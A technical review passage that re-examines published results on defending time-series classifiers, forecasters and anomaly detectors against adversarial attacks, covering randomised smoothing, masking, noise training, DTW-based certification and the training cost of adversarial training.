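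The theoretical case for masks uses the variance formula that Han applied to averaged networks. A network's margin is the score of the top label minus the score of a rival. If the margin under noise follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, the top label beats that rival with probability $\Phi(\mu/s)$. Averaging over masks lowers $s$. With five masks whose outputs have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls by 40%. If $\mu$ and $s$ were both 1 before averaging, the probability would rise from 84% to 90%, and with two classes the certified radius would grow by 29%.

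The actual correlation is probably much higher, because the five masks apply to the same noisy copy and each keeps 90% of its points. For a classifier that adds up weighted points, the noise that passes through two such random masks has a correlation of about 0.9. Averaging five masks then lowers the variance by only 8% and raises the radius by about 4%. Masking also removes signal, but the proof assumes that the mask has almost no effect on the average output. Averaging helps only if $\mu$ is positive. If the network tends to favour a wrong label, a smaller spread makes that label more certain.

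On InceptionTime at $\sigma$ = 0.4, the effect of masks differed sharply between datasets:

| Dataset | Noise alone | Five networks | Random masks | Continuous masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SyntheticControl | 0.902 (99.7%) | 0.912 (99.7%) | 0.808 (84.0%) | 0.776 (91.0%) |
| CBF | 0.979 (100%) | 0.981 (100%) | 0.978 (99.9%) | 0.979 (100%) |
| ChlorineConcentration | 0.243 (59.5%) | 0.361 (61.7%) | 0.532 (58.5%) | 0.540 (60.4%) |
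| CricketX | 0.814 (83.1%) | 0.862 (84.6%) | 0.862 (84.4%) | 0.874 (81.5%) |

On CricketX, masks raised the average radius by 6% or 7%, about as much as five networks did. On CBF, they had no room to improve it because nearly every vote was already unanimous. On SyntheticControl, masks lowered both the radius and the accuracy. They more than doubled the radius only on ChlorineConcentration, and that result is the hardest to interpret.

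### A large radius on a classifier that has learned little

ChlorineConcentration's three classes contain 1,000, 1,000 and 2,307 series, according to *Chlorine concentration data set*, a documentation page for the R programming language. A classifier that assigned every series to the largest class would be right 53.6% of the time across the whole dataset, though the share in the test series alone may differ slightly. No perturbation could change its prediction, so its true robustness would be unlimited and its certified radius would depend only on the amount of noise and the number of copies.

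At $\sigma$ = 1.6, every network in the study comes close to this. Across three networks, with and without masks or averaging, accuracy on ChlorineConcentration is between 53.7% and 55.1%, and the average radius is between 2.86 and 3.75. These radii are the largest in the study, but they aren't useful evidence of protection, because they are almost certainly the result of noise obscuring the signal and the networks usually returning the most common label.

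The problem already affects the results at $\sigma$ = 0.4, where accuracy is 57% to 62%. With less noise, the networks had clearly learned more, but the advantage of masks was less certain. At $\sigma$ = 0.2, random masks raised InceptionTime's average radius from 0.188 to 0.246 but lowered its accuracy from 74.6% to 66.8%. Five networks raised the radius only to 0.201 but also raised accuracy to 75.4%.

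An even starker case is SyntheticControl, where random masks at $\sigma$ = 1.6 raised InceptionTime's average radius from 1.18 to 1.47 while accuracy fell from 98.7% to 45.0%.

A better measure is certified accuracy, the share of series that a classifier both labels correctly and certifies up to a given distance. Dong and colleagues plot it for ChlorineConcentration and find that masks keep it higher as the distance grows. But a classifier that always chose the largest class would score about 53.6% at every distance up to the sampling limit, so a curve is weak evidence for a defence unless it stays above that level.

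### Attacks on the smoothed classifiers

Dong and colleagues also attacked the classifiers with a version of PGD that limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation. The table gives the attack success rates, with $\sigma$ = 0.4 for the smoothed classifiers.

| Dataset and budget | No defence | Noise alone | Five networks | Random masks | Continuous masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChlorineConcentration, 0.25 | 98% | 55% | 35% | 24% | 26% |
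| ChlorineConcentration, 0.50 | 99% | 79% | 54% | 47% | 50% |
| ChlorineConcentration, 1.00 | 100% | 96% | 93% | 84% | 87% |
| CricketX, 0.25 | 22% | 12% | 8% | 10% | 9% |
| CricketX, 0.50 | 43% | 18% | 14% | 18% | 20% |
| CricketX, 1.00 | 67% | 32% | 25% | 33% | 39% |

The attack's success rate on ChlorineConcentration falls from 98% to 24%, which is the study's most striking result but overstates the benefit. About 40% of the series were misclassified before any attack, so the 24% can't include those errors. If it covers only the series that the classifier first got right, robust accuracy with random masks is at most 58.5% × 0.76, or about 44%. Noise alone gives about 27%. Both are lower than the 53.6% accuracy of always choosing the largest class, which no attack can reduce.

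The budget is also small. Spread evenly over 166 points, a Euclidean length of 0.25 is a change of about 0.02 per point, a fifth of Han's limit.

CricketX is the more informative dataset because InceptionTime's accuracy there stayed above 80%. Noise alone accounted for most of the reduction in the attack's success rate, which fell from 67% to 32% at the largest budget. Adding random masks made almost no further difference, and adding continuous masks made the result worse at budgets of 0.50 and above. Averaging five networks worked best at every budget, though at 0.25 its lead over noise alone was only about four percentage points on a test set of 390 series.

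Han's study had no control that averaged networks using the same augmentation. The five networks here come close to one, and averaging them lowered the attack success rate at every budget on both datasets. This suggests that part of the Average Defence's gain would not need five different augmentations.

### Which networks tolerate masks, and how many points to keep

Masks worked poorly on LSTM-FCN. On CricketX at $\sigma$ = 0.4, its accuracy fell from 72.6% with noise alone to 68.7% with random masks and 67.2% with continuous ones, while the average radius barely changed. Masks also lowered accuracy at all five noise levels on all three Cricket datasets. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the recurrent part of the network, where a missing value can disturb every later step, whereas a convolutional filter can still use neighbouring values. They recommend masks only for convolutional and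 attention-based networks.

SyntheticControl does not fit this explanation. At $\sigma$ = 0.4, random masks lowered LSTM-FCN's accuracy on this dataset by 3.6 points, compared with 15.7 for InceptionTime and 9.7 for MACNN. The dataset seems to matter as much as the type of network. SyntheticControl's series have only 60 points, so masking six of them may more easily remove a short pattern.

Certified accuracy also depends on the share of points the masks keep. On CricketX, it was highest when the masks kept nearly every point, and was then close to the result without masks. It fell as the masks removed more points, and fell faster with random masks than with continuous ones, which leave longer stretches intact for the convolutional filters. Heavier masking like Han's would therefore probably weaken the guarantee.

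The number of masks had less effect. On ChlorineConcentration, the benefit levelled off at about five random masks or ten continuous ones. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that results can be unstable because they depend on which masks are drawn. They keep the masks fixed so that the same input always gives the same output, which they say their theorem requires. But Cohen's theorem allows $f$ to be random, so they could draw new masks for each noisy copy without losing the guarantee.

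### Guarantees for series that speed up or slow down

A Euclidean radius treats a small delay as a large change. The series 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 contain the same spike one step apart, but their Euclidean distance is 1.41. Dynamic time warping (DTW) first aligns two series by stretching parts of them in time, then adds up the remaining differences. The DTW distance between these two series is 0.

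A DTW limit gives attackers more freedom than the same Euclidean limit, because it permits every perturbation the Euclidean limit permits, plus many shifts and stretches. DTW uses the alignment that gives the smallest distance, so the distance under any other alignment, including the Euclidean pairing of points at the same time step, is at least as large. *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain* (2022) uses this fact to build attacks. An attacker can choose any alignment and, by keeping the distance under that alignment within the limit, be sure of staying within the DTW limit.

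Only one guarantee for warped series appears to have come out in 2025 or 2026, and it covers anomaly detection instead of classification. An anomaly detector gives each stretch of a series a score and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. Liu, Alpcan and colleagues (2026), in *Fortifying Time Series*, adapt randomised smoothing to such detectors:

1. Add Gaussian noise to a window of 50 points 1,000 times, reduce the noise with a denoising step and compute a score for each copy.
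2. Use the median score to decide whether to raise the alarm.
3. Calculate the Euclidean radius $r$ within which the decision can't change.
4. Convert $r$ into a DTW radius $e$.

The conversion starts from how far the series itself could move through warping. With a warping window of four steps, let $\Delta_i$ be the largest difference between point $i$ and any point up to four steps away. Let $R_w$ be the square root of the sum of all $\Delta_i^2$, and let $M$ be the largest $\Delta_i$. The certified DTW radius is then

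$$e = \begin{cases}\sqrt{M^2 + r^2 - R_w^2} - M & \text{if } r > R_w\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The guarantee requires a Euclidean ball large enough to contain every permitted warp, so it suits flat series best. It does not require the detector to be insensitive to timing. With $\sigma$ = 0.5 and 1,000 copies, $r$ should be at most about 1.23. If the window never varies by more than 0.1 within four steps, $R_w$ is at most 0.71 and the DTW radius can reach about 0.91. If the series rises by 0.2 at each step, as in the earlier slope example, every $\Delta_i$ is 0.8 and $R_w$ is 5.7, so the DTW radius is zero.

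Liu and colleagues tested three detectors on eight datasets. At $\sigma$ = 0.5, the average certified radius ranged from 0.011 to 0.351, and the share of windows with any guarantee from 11% to almost 100%. That share was lower on some datasets with many channels, where warping can change more values. A few of the largest radii exceed 2.2, nearly twice what the stated settings should allow, so those figures are doubtful.

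Here too, a guarantee can cover almost all windows even when the model is useless. On a credit card dataset, the method certified 99.86% of windows for a detector called COUTA, the highest share in the study, but COUTA's F1 score fell from 0.192 to 0.003. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of anomalies found.

Liu and colleagues also attacked COUTA with a DTW budget of 1.0. On one UCR series, F1 was 0.084 without a defence, 0.761 with ordinary randomised smoothing and 0.948 with the new method. On a set of spacecraft measurements, the three scores were 0.694, 0.672 and 0.784. The budget was several times larger than the average certified radius, so the guarantee did not cover most of these attacks. Calculating a guarantee also does not change a detector's output, so the improvement over ordinary smoothing presumably came from using the median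 and the denoising step.

Liu and colleagues leave classification to future work. The conversion needs only a Euclidean radius, so in principle it would also apply to a smoothed classifier, but many series that classifiers handle have sharp features. A single spike of height 3 on a flat line gives $\Delta_i$ = 3 at nine points and an $R_w$ of 9. Even the largest average radius that Dong and colleagues report, 3.75, would be too small to guarantee any robustness to warping for this series.

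## Do the same augmentations protect forecasting and anomaly detection?

Training on noisy series can make a forecaster much harder to attack, but the benefit depends heavily on how the attack is limited. There is far less evidence on anomaly detection, and the main study of masking did not include an adversarial attack.

### What an attack means without a class label

A forecaster reads past values and outputs future ones, so there is no label to change. The attacker tries to push the forecast far from where it was, or towards a chosen target. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, build such targets from the model's own forecast $\hat y_t$:

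$$y_t = a\,\hat y_t + c_t$$

Setting $a$ to −1 turns the forecast upside down, while a $c_t$ that grows with time adds a false trend.

Forecasts are more or less accurate rather than right or wrong, so studies report error instead of robust accuracy. A common measure is normalised deviation, the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the true values. If a model forecasts demand of 90 and then 105, and actual demand is 80 and then 120, the normalised deviation is (10 + 15)/(80 + 120), or 0.125. The error under attack can be low just because the model was accurate to begin with. Zhang and colleagues therefore also divide the rise in error by the original error, though they warn that this exaggerates an attack's effect when the original error is tiny.

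An anomaly detector scores each series and flags those with high scores. An attacker can raise the score of a normal series to cause a false alarm, or lower the score of an abnormal one to hide it. A defence against the first attack may not work against the second.

### Noise in training and at prediction

Yoon, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, tested noise on DeepAR, a recurrent network that forecasts one step at a time and produces many possible futures, called sample paths. Their attacker may change a series $X$ by at most $\eta$, measured relative to its values:

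$$\sqrt{\sum_t \left(\frac{\delta_t}{X_t}\right)^2} \le \eta$$

With 96 hours of history, $\eta$ = 1 allows a change of about 10% to every value, or the doubling of a single one.

They used noise in two ways. Noise training multiplies every value in the training data by $1+\zeta_t$, where $\zeta_t$ is drawn separately for each point with a standard deviation of 0.1. This changes both the network's inputs and the values it learns to forecast. Smoothing does not change the network. It draws each of 100 sample paths from a new noisy copy of the input, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 (0.1 on Electricity). The table gives the normalised deviation at the last forecast step, averaged over ten runs.

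| Dataset and attack limit | No defence | Smoothing | Noise training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange Rate, no attack | 0.036 | 0.043 | 0.022 | 0.023 |
| Exchange Rate, $\eta$ = 0.6 | 0.164 | 0.142 | 0.035 | 0.031 |
| Exchange Rate, $\eta$ = 1.4 | 0.243 | 0.230 | 0.215 | 0.191 |
| M4-Daily, no attack | 0.062 | 0.065 | 0.056 | 0.055 |
| M4-Daily, $\eta$ = 0.6 | 0.247 | 0.209 | 0.084 | 0.085 |
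| M4-Daily, $\eta$ = 1.4 | 0.442 | 0.392 | 0.493 | 0.415 |
| Traffic, no attack | 0.183 | 0.229 | 0.179 | 0.213 |
| Traffic, $\eta$ = 0.6 | 0.309 | 0.296 | 0.279 | 0.272 |
| Traffic, $\eta$ = 1.4 | 0.561 | 0.491 | 0.505 | 0.464 |
| Electricity, no attack | 0.093 | 0.093 | 0.086 | 0.086 |
| Electricity, $\eta$ = 0.6 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.208 | 0.208 |
| Electricity, $\eta$ = 1.4 | 0.538 | 0.537 | 0.423 | 0.422 |

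At $\eta$ = 0.6, noise training removed about 90% of the damage (the rise in error caused by the attack) on Exchange Rate and 85% on M4-Daily, but only 21% on Traffic and 27% on Electricity. Against the strongest attack, the benefit nearly vanished on Exchange Rate, and on M4-Daily the noise-trained network did worse than the undefended one. Smoothing alone helped much less. It was most useful when combined with noise training against strong attacks. On M4-Daily, for example, adding it reduced the error from 0.493 to 0.415.

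These gains are larger than the classification results would suggest, and the type of limit on the attack may explain part of the difference. Spreading weight over many points, as noise training did in the earlier linear example, doesn't help when the attack has a per-point limit, but it does help under a Euclidean limit like this one. A forecaster that repeats yesterday's exchange rate is off by 60% if an attacker uses a budget of 0.6 on yesterday's value. One that averages the last 25 days can be moved by only about 12%, because the attacker has to divide the same budget among 25 values. Noise of 10% is far larger than a normal daily move in an exchange rate, so training with it strongly favours averaging.

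The search for perturbations may also have made the defences look stronger than they are. Yoon and colleagues ran it with various penalties on the perturbation's size and kept the most damaging result that satisfied the limit. If few of those penalties produced perturbations of the right size for a noise-trained network, the network's measured error at moderate $\eta$ would be too low.

Smoothing also guarantees a limit on how far a forecast can move, whereas for a classifier it guarantees that the label stays the same. For a bell-shaped smoothed forecast with standard deviation $s$, the theorem limits the shift in its average under a small perturbation to about $s/\sigma$ times the perturbation's length. The guarantee is therefore weaker when the forecast is less certain. If the forecast has a standard deviation of 10 units and $\sigma$ is 0.5, a relative perturbation of length 0.1 can move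 its average by at most about 2 units.

In a second test, Yoon and colleagues appended one false observation to a series and measured how much the later forecasts changed. This is closer to a faulty sensor than to an optimised attack. When the false value was double the true one, the forecasts on M4-Daily changed by 26.9% without a defence and 9.7% with noise training. Smoothing, which in this test applied noise only to the time steps after the original series, made no real difference when added to noise training (9.9%).

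### Is multiplicative noise a form of scaling?

Liu, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, also used multiplicative noise, which resembles scaling on paper. Their printed formula contains a misprint, but their description and their plots of noisy series make the operation clear:

$$\tilde X_{i,t} = X_{i,t}\,(1+\varepsilon_{i,t}), \qquad \varepsilon_{i,t} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

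This augmentation multiplies each time step $t$ of each series $i$ by its own random factor, whereas scaling uses one factor for a whole series. Over 96 steps the independent factors mostly cancel out, so with $\sigma$ = 0.1 they change the overall level of a fairly constant series by only about 1%, compared with 10% for the scaling that Um and colleagues used.

The effect on training differs too. For small noise, the extra term in the average loss is

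$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_t X_t^2\,\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial X_t^2}$$

Multiplicative noise penalises curvature at each point separately, with more weight on large values, whereas scaling penalises it only along one line. Multiplicative noise is therefore best understood as jitter proportional to each value. Neither forecasting study tests scaling.

True scaling might have little effect in DeepAR anyway, because the network divides each series by a scale computed from that series. This would largely cancel a factor applied to the whole series.

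### Attacks through other series

Liu, Park and colleagues studied a network called DeepVAR, which forecasts ten related series together. The attacker wants to spoil the forecast of one or two target series without touching their history. In the simpler of two attacks, the attacker:

1. runs PGD on the histories to push the target's forecast towards half or double its original value;
2. ranks the other series by how much PGD changed them;
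3. keeps the changes to the top few and discards the rest.

No value may change by more than half of the largest past observation, a much looser limit than the tenth of a standard deviation in Han. The second attack instead learns a probability distribution over perturbations and randomly picks which series to change.

Error here is weighted quantile loss. A probabilistic forecaster might put its 90% quantile at 80, meaning it expects the true value to be below 80 nine times out of ten. If the value turns out to be 100, the loss is 2 × 0.9 × 20/100, or 0.36. If the quantile were 120 instead, the loss would be 0.04, because the loss for a 90% quantile penalises overestimates less than underestimates. The reported score averages the losses for nine quantiles from 10% to 90%.

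The study compares noise training, noise training followed by smoothing, and a form of adversarial training called the min-max defence. In this defence, a second network learns sparse perturbations that raise the forecaster's error, and the forecaster trains on them. The table gives the loss under the simpler attack.

| Dataset and series attacked | No defence | Noise training | Noise training and smoothing | Min-max |
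|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, none | 0.228 | 0.157 | 0.153 | 0.184 |
| Traffic, 1 | 0.219 | 0.154 | 0.153 | 0.170 |
| Traffic, 3 | 0.215 | 0.188 | 0.189 | 0.169 |
| Traffic, 5 | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.265 | 0.169 |
| Traffic, 9 | 0.464 | 0.406 | 0.424 | 0.197 |
| Electricity, none | 0.285 | 0.229 | 0.218 | 0.215 |
| Electricity, 1 | 0.341 | 0.295 | 0.283 | 0.299 |
| Electricity, 3 | 0.456 | 0.366 | 0.376 | 0.378 |
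| Electricity, 5 | 0.577 | 0.555 | 0.556 | 0.527 |
| Electricity, 9 | 0.828 | 0.841 | 0.833 | 0.750 |

Noise training gives a lower loss than no defence in nine of the ten rows, but mostly because its loss is already lower before the attack. With nine series attacked, the loss on Traffic rises by 0.235 without a defence and by 0.249 with noise training. On Electricity the rises are 0.543 and 0.612. The noise-trained network is therefore about as vulnerable to the attack as the undefended one. This fits the linear example, although the network, the attack and the attack size also differ from those in the DeepAR experiments. Adding smoothing to noise training gives almost no further benefit.

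Min-max training limited the rise on Traffic to 0.013, but the rise on Electricity was 0.535, hardly smaller than without a defence. The attack was unreliable when it could change only a few series. On Traffic, changing one or three series slightly lowered the undefended model's loss. This can happen because the attacker moves the forecast away from its original value, not from the true value, which sometimes brings a bad forecast closer to the truth.

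Other results are just as mixed. For daily Wikipedia page views, with nine series attacked, noise training lowered the loss from 0.628 to 0.436, and min-max training to 0.219. On New York taxi rides, noise training made almost no difference (2.56 against 2.55). Under the second attack on Electricity, noise training raised the loss from 0.436 to 0.592 with one series attacked but lowered it from 1.03 to 0.81 with nine. Small differences are unreliable because the reported spreads are wide, at about ±0.4 around the undefended loss of 0.828 in the table.

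Noise of 10% may have been too weak for attacks this large. On Electricity, raising $\sigma$ to 0.3 lowered the loss with smoothing to 0.734 when all nine series were attacked, slightly below the loss with min-max training. But without an attack, that setting gave a higher loss than using no defence.

The ranking also reversed on Informer, a transformer that gives a single forecast instead of a distribution. With nine series attacked on Traffic, its mean squared error for a 24-hour forecast was 1.31. Noise training reduced this to 0.83, while min-max training increased it to 2.18. For 168-hour forecasts, all four versions had errors between 1.18 and 1.29. As with white noise and Gaussian filtering in classification, no defence was best on every network.

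### Masks trained against an anomaly detector

Hojjati and Armanfard (2026), in *ARTA*, replace random masks with masks that a second network, the generator, learns to aim at an anomaly detector's weak points. The detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses a series and tries to reconstruct it. Its anomaly score is the reconstruction error. Training uses only normal data:

1. The detector first trains alone for a few passes.
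2. The generator reads a series $X$ and outputs a mask $M$ with a value between 0 and 1 for each time step.
3. The masked series is $\tilde X = M \odot X + (1-M) \odot B$, where $\odot$ multiplies point by point and $B$ is each sensor's mean. A mask value of 0 replaces the reading with the mean.
4. The generator updates its weights to raise the detector's score on $\tilde X$, with a penalty meant to keep the masked stretches short.
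5. The detector updates its weights to lower its score on both $X$ and $\tilde X$, and steps 2 to 5 repeat.

The generator is not used at prediction time. Training only teaches the detector not to raise its score on altered normal data, so it addresses false alarms but not hidden anomalies.

The published penalty, $\lambda \lVert M \rVert_1$, seems to contradict its stated purpose. A mask value of 1 keeps a point, so penalising large values of $M$ pushes the generator to remove more of the series, not less. Either the code penalises $1-M$ or the explanation of why the penalty helps is wrong.

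The experiments don't test random masks. The closest comparison is a static generator, which makes masks but does not adapt them to the detector. Across ten datasets, the plain autoencoder averages 0.227 on VUS-PR, a detection score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall over all alarm thresholds and allows some leeway at the edges of an anomaly. The static generator raises the average to 0.290 and the full method raises it to 0.403. Masks that don't adapt gave about a third of the full gain, similar to how random signs compared with gradient signs in the ResNet experiments by Sarkar and colleagues. But these scores measure detection on unattacked data, so they don't directly measure robustness.

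Another experiment is relevant to random zeroing and segment zeroing. Replacing masked points with zero instead of the sensor's mean lowered the average score from 0.403 to 0.379, with drops on nine of the ten datasets. Hojjati and Armanfard attribute the drop to unnatural jumps in the series, like those that Han's masks can create in raw data.

Hojjati and Armanfard's method trains against an adversary, but they tested its robustness only with random corruption, which is a poor guide to performance under attack. They replaced 1% to 20% of values with extreme ones, added Gaussian noise, or added slowly varying noise with up to a tenth of the signal's power. As the corruption increased, the method's detection performance declined more slowly than that of three rival methods on three datasets.

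Their stability theorem limits how much a small perturbation can change the score of a masked series, and the limit is tight when the mask removes most of the input. But the deployed detector reads the whole series. In that case the limit is no tighter than for any other detector whose score is equally sensitive to its input, so the theorem does not show that the deployed detector is more robust than those detectors.

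The little evidence on how adding noise at prediction performs under attack comes from the smoothed anomaly detectors described in connection with warping. Ordinary randomised smoothing helped greatly on one dataset but not on another.

### Pretrained forecasters and medical signals

Newer forecasting models are trained once on a large collection of series and then forecast unfamiliar ones without further training. Zhang and colleagues attacked six of them, including TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai, and found all six vulnerable to small perturbations that could reverse a trend or shift a forecast in time. They suggest that two features of model design and training, structural sparsity and pretraining on several tasks, may protect against such attacks. Smoothing would be the easiest augmentation to add because it needs no retraining, but no test of noise or masking on these models under attack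 appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026.

Zhang and colleagues found that the last time steps before the forecast were the most vulnerable, so their attack changes those by default. Randomly placed masks would often miss these steps. A mask that covered them would remove the perturbation, but also the most recent data, which forecasts usually depend on most.

No study from these two years appears to report how input noise or masking performs against adversarial examples for heart and brain recordings either. The closest result still comes from the 2024 backdoor study of brain–computer interfaces, in which noise generally gave no significant protection.

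## How much training and prediction time does each defence add?

In Han's measurements, InceptionTime takes 6% to 14% longer to train with a single augmentation. The Average Defence takes 6.5 times as long as ordinary training, and adversarial training takes 22 times as long. The figure for adversarial training depends heavily on the number of attack steps, which Han set to 40. Work on images often uses ten, seven or even one. With ten or fewer steps, adversarial training would take about as long as the Average Defence, or less time.

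### Training times on two networks

The table gives the total time to train InceptionTime on the full UCR archive. Han does not give the unit. If the figures are in seconds, ordinary training took about 22 hours on one graphics card, the Average Defence about six days and adversarial training about 20 days.

| Defence | Training time | Compared with no defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78,252 | – |
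| Random zeroing | 82,934 | +6.0% |
| Jitter | 83,729 | +7.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 83,846 | +7.1% |
| Gaussian filtering | 88,760 | +13.4% |
| Segment zeroing | 89,265 | +14.1% |
| Shuffle Defence | 98,404 | +25.8% |
| Distillation | 238,894 | 3.1 times |
| Average Defence | 506,787 | 6.5 times |
| Adversarial training | 1,725,338 | 22 times |

The training time for the Average Defence is the sum of the times for six separate training runs. The first six rows add up to 506,786, one less than the published figure, presumably because of rounding. The six networks don't depend on one another, so with six graphics cards they could train in parallel and finish in about 89,265, the time of the slowest. Adversarial training is harder to split up because each attack step starts from the result of the previous one.

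The Shuffle Defence should take close to the average time of its six options, 84,464, but it took longer than the slowest of them. On ResNet18 it also took 23% longer than ordinary training, so switching between operations probably adds time.

Han ran ResNet18 on fewer datasets, so only the ratios are comparable:

| Defence on ResNet18 | Training time | Compared with no defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,751 | – |
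| Shuffle Defence | 7,097 | +23.4% |
| Distillation | 12,802 | 2.2 times |
| Average Defence | 34,916 | 6.1 times |
| Adversarial training | 220,922 | 38 times |

If the Average Defence's time is again the sum of six runs, the five augmented ResNet18s took on average only 1.4% longer to train than the plain one. On InceptionTime the average was 9.5%. Han gives one figure per defence with no spread, so the ranking of the five augmentations by speed may not hold on another machine. The finding that a single augmentation adds little training time is more likely to hold.

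### The cost of each attack step

An ordinary training update needs one forward pass, which computes the loss, and one backward pass, which computes how to change the weights. An attack with $K$ steps needs $K$ more pairs of passes before the update can happen. Adversarial training should therefore cost about

$$\frac{\text{time with } K \text{ attack steps}}{\text{time of ordinary training}} \approx K+1$$

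By this count, adversarial training needs 2 times as many passes as ordinary training with a one-step attack, 8 times as many with seven steps and 41 times as many with 40. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, counts passes the same way, with 2 forward and 2 backward passes per batch for FGSM, 3 of each for two-step PGD and 11 of each for ten-step PGD.

Measured times on images fit the formula well. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) reports times for three kinds of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. "Free" adversarial training took 13.1 seconds per epoch. It uses each backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation, so an epoch takes about as long as an epoch of ordinary training. Training with one FGSM step took 25.4 seconds per epoch, and training with seven PGD steps took 104.9 seconds, which are 1.9 and 8.0 times as long as the free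 method.

However, free training took 80 epochs to reach 45% robust accuracy, compared with 15 for the one-step method and 10 for seven-step PGD. The total training times were 17.4, 6.3 and 17.5 minutes, respectively.

Han's adversarial training took 38 times as long as ordinary training on ResNet18, close to the predicted 41, but only 22 times as long on InceptionTime. The ratios are probably below the prediction because an attack step needs the gradient for the series but not for the weights, so it can take less time than a training update. Some work, such as loading data, also takes the same time regardless of the number of attack steps, which probably lowers the ratios further.

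Dividing Han's extra time by the 40 steps gives a rough estimate for other values of $K$. Each step adds 53% of the ordinary training time on InceptionTime and 94% on ResNet18.

| Attack steps | Formula | InceptionTime | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 7 | 8 | 4.7 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 11 | 6.3 | 10.4 |
| 40 | 41 | 22 (measured) | 38 (measured) |
| Average Defence, for comparison | – | 6.5 (measured) | 6.1 (measured) |

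The figures for one step may be too low. Han trains on natural and adversarial series together, which doubles the number of series in each update, so the true figure could be up to about 3. That is still less than half the figure for the Average Defence.

By these estimates, the Average Defence trains faster than adversarial training only if the attack has at least 11 steps on InceptionTime, or six on ResNet18. Han's headline claim, that the ensemble needs less than a third of the resources of PGD-based adversarial training, holds only if the attack has at least 36 steps on InceptionTime and 19 on ResNet18. The experiment used 40 steps, so the claim is true there, but it depends as much on that choice as on the ensemble.

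Wong and colleagues compared 40-step PGD training with one-step training on handwritten digits. Under a PGD attack with a limit of 0.3, robust accuracy was 89.9% after 40-step training and 88.8% after one-step training, so the 39 extra steps added about one percentage point.

Han's steps may have been too small to use the whole perturbation budget, which would make them an even less efficient use of time. Seven steps of 0.02 would cover the whole budget in about a fifth of the time.

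### Is the ensemble cheaper than fast adversarial training?

Han also states that the Average Defence saves more resources than a fast adversarial training method, but the study has no measurement of one. It cites Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Fast Adversarial Training with Learnable Adversarial Initialization*, who worked only on images. Their method, FGSM-SDI, has three steps:

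1. Compute the sign of the gradient for an image.
2. Give the image and these signs to a small second network, which proposes a starting perturbation.
3. Take one FGSM step from there and train on the result.

Each update therefore needs about three pairs of passes, plus a little computation for the second network. The table gives Jia and colleagues' results for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. The third column assumes that random-start FGSM takes exactly twice as long as ordinary training. Robust accuracy is measured under a ten-step PGD attack, first for the best version of the network saved during training and then for the final one.

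| Training method | Minutes | Estimated multiple of ordinary training | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from a random start | 51 | 2.0 | 42.3% | 0.1% |
| FGSM-SDI | 83 | 3.3 | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| FGSM-GA | 178 | 7.0 | 49.2% | 48.7% |
| Ten-step PGD | 265 | 10.4 | 53.8% | 53.4% |

Han's claim that the Average Defence ensemble is faster than fast adversarial training is probably wrong, unless fast adversarial training is much slower on time series than on images. FGSM-SDI, the fast method from Jia and colleagues, takes about 3.3 times as long as ordinary training, and the Average Defence takes about 6.5 times as long. The claim may come from comparing the two methods' times as fractions of PGD training time, which Jia and colleagues report as one-third for FGSM-SDI and which is 29% for Han's ensemble. Those fractions aren't comparable because Jia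 and colleagues' PGD baseline has ten steps and Han's has 40.

No one appears to have published timings of one-step adversarial training for time-series classifiers. Based on the estimates above, it should take 1.5 to 3 times as long as ordinary training, so the experiment would need little compute.

### How one-step training fails

The table also shows the main danger of one-step training, since the final network trained with random-start FGSM classified 83.8% of untouched images correctly but only 0.1% of attacked ones. Wong and colleagues call this catastrophic overfitting. At some point in training, accuracy against PGD suddenly drops to zero, even on the training data. Accuracy on untouched images stays high or even rises, so it can't be used to detect the drop.

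In experiments by Wong and colleagues, FGSM training that started from the unaltered image ended with 0% robust accuracy. Starting from a random point within the perturbation limit and taking a slightly larger step raised this to 46.1%. Seven-step PGD training reached 50.7% on the same accelerated schedule, but took 69 minutes instead of 12. Wong and colleagues call one-step training as effective as PGD training, which is true of the originally published PGD result (45.8%) but not of the 50.7% result.

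Researchers disagree somewhat about why the random start helps. FGSM from an unaltered image moves each pixel by the full limit or not at all, so the network never trains on anything in between. Wong and colleagues suggest that the network overfits to this narrow set of examples. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) concludes that the random start helps by shortening the average perturbation, since FGSM's linear approximation works better over a shorter distance, and not by adding variety. This would also explain the paper's finding that the random start stops working at larger perturbation limits.

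Longer training brings the collapse back too. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), a random start only delayed it from about epoch 20 to epoch 70. Han trained for 1,000 epochs, so one-step training on that schedule would be at serious risk of collapse. The epoch counts are not directly comparable, though. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, while many UCR datasets have a few hundred training series or fewer, so an epoch on those datasets contains far fewer updates.

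The simplest safeguard is to run PGD on a small batch of training data occasionally and stop training when robust accuracy falls. In Wong and colleagues' test, this kept the network trained with FGSM without a random start from collapsing, but its robust accuracy reached only 38.9%. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) lists several later remedies. N-FGSM uses a stronger perturbation, omits the clipping step and needs no more passes than ordinary FGSM. GradAlign, which Jia and colleagues call FGSM-GA, keeps the gradients for clean and attacked images similar. It prevented the collapse in the table above, but its training time relative to ordinary training was about the same as the Average Defence's.

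A fairer test of the Average Defence would give each method the same training time. In the time it takes to train the defence's six networks, one could train about three networks with one-step adversarial training and average those.

### Attacking fewer examples, or starting later

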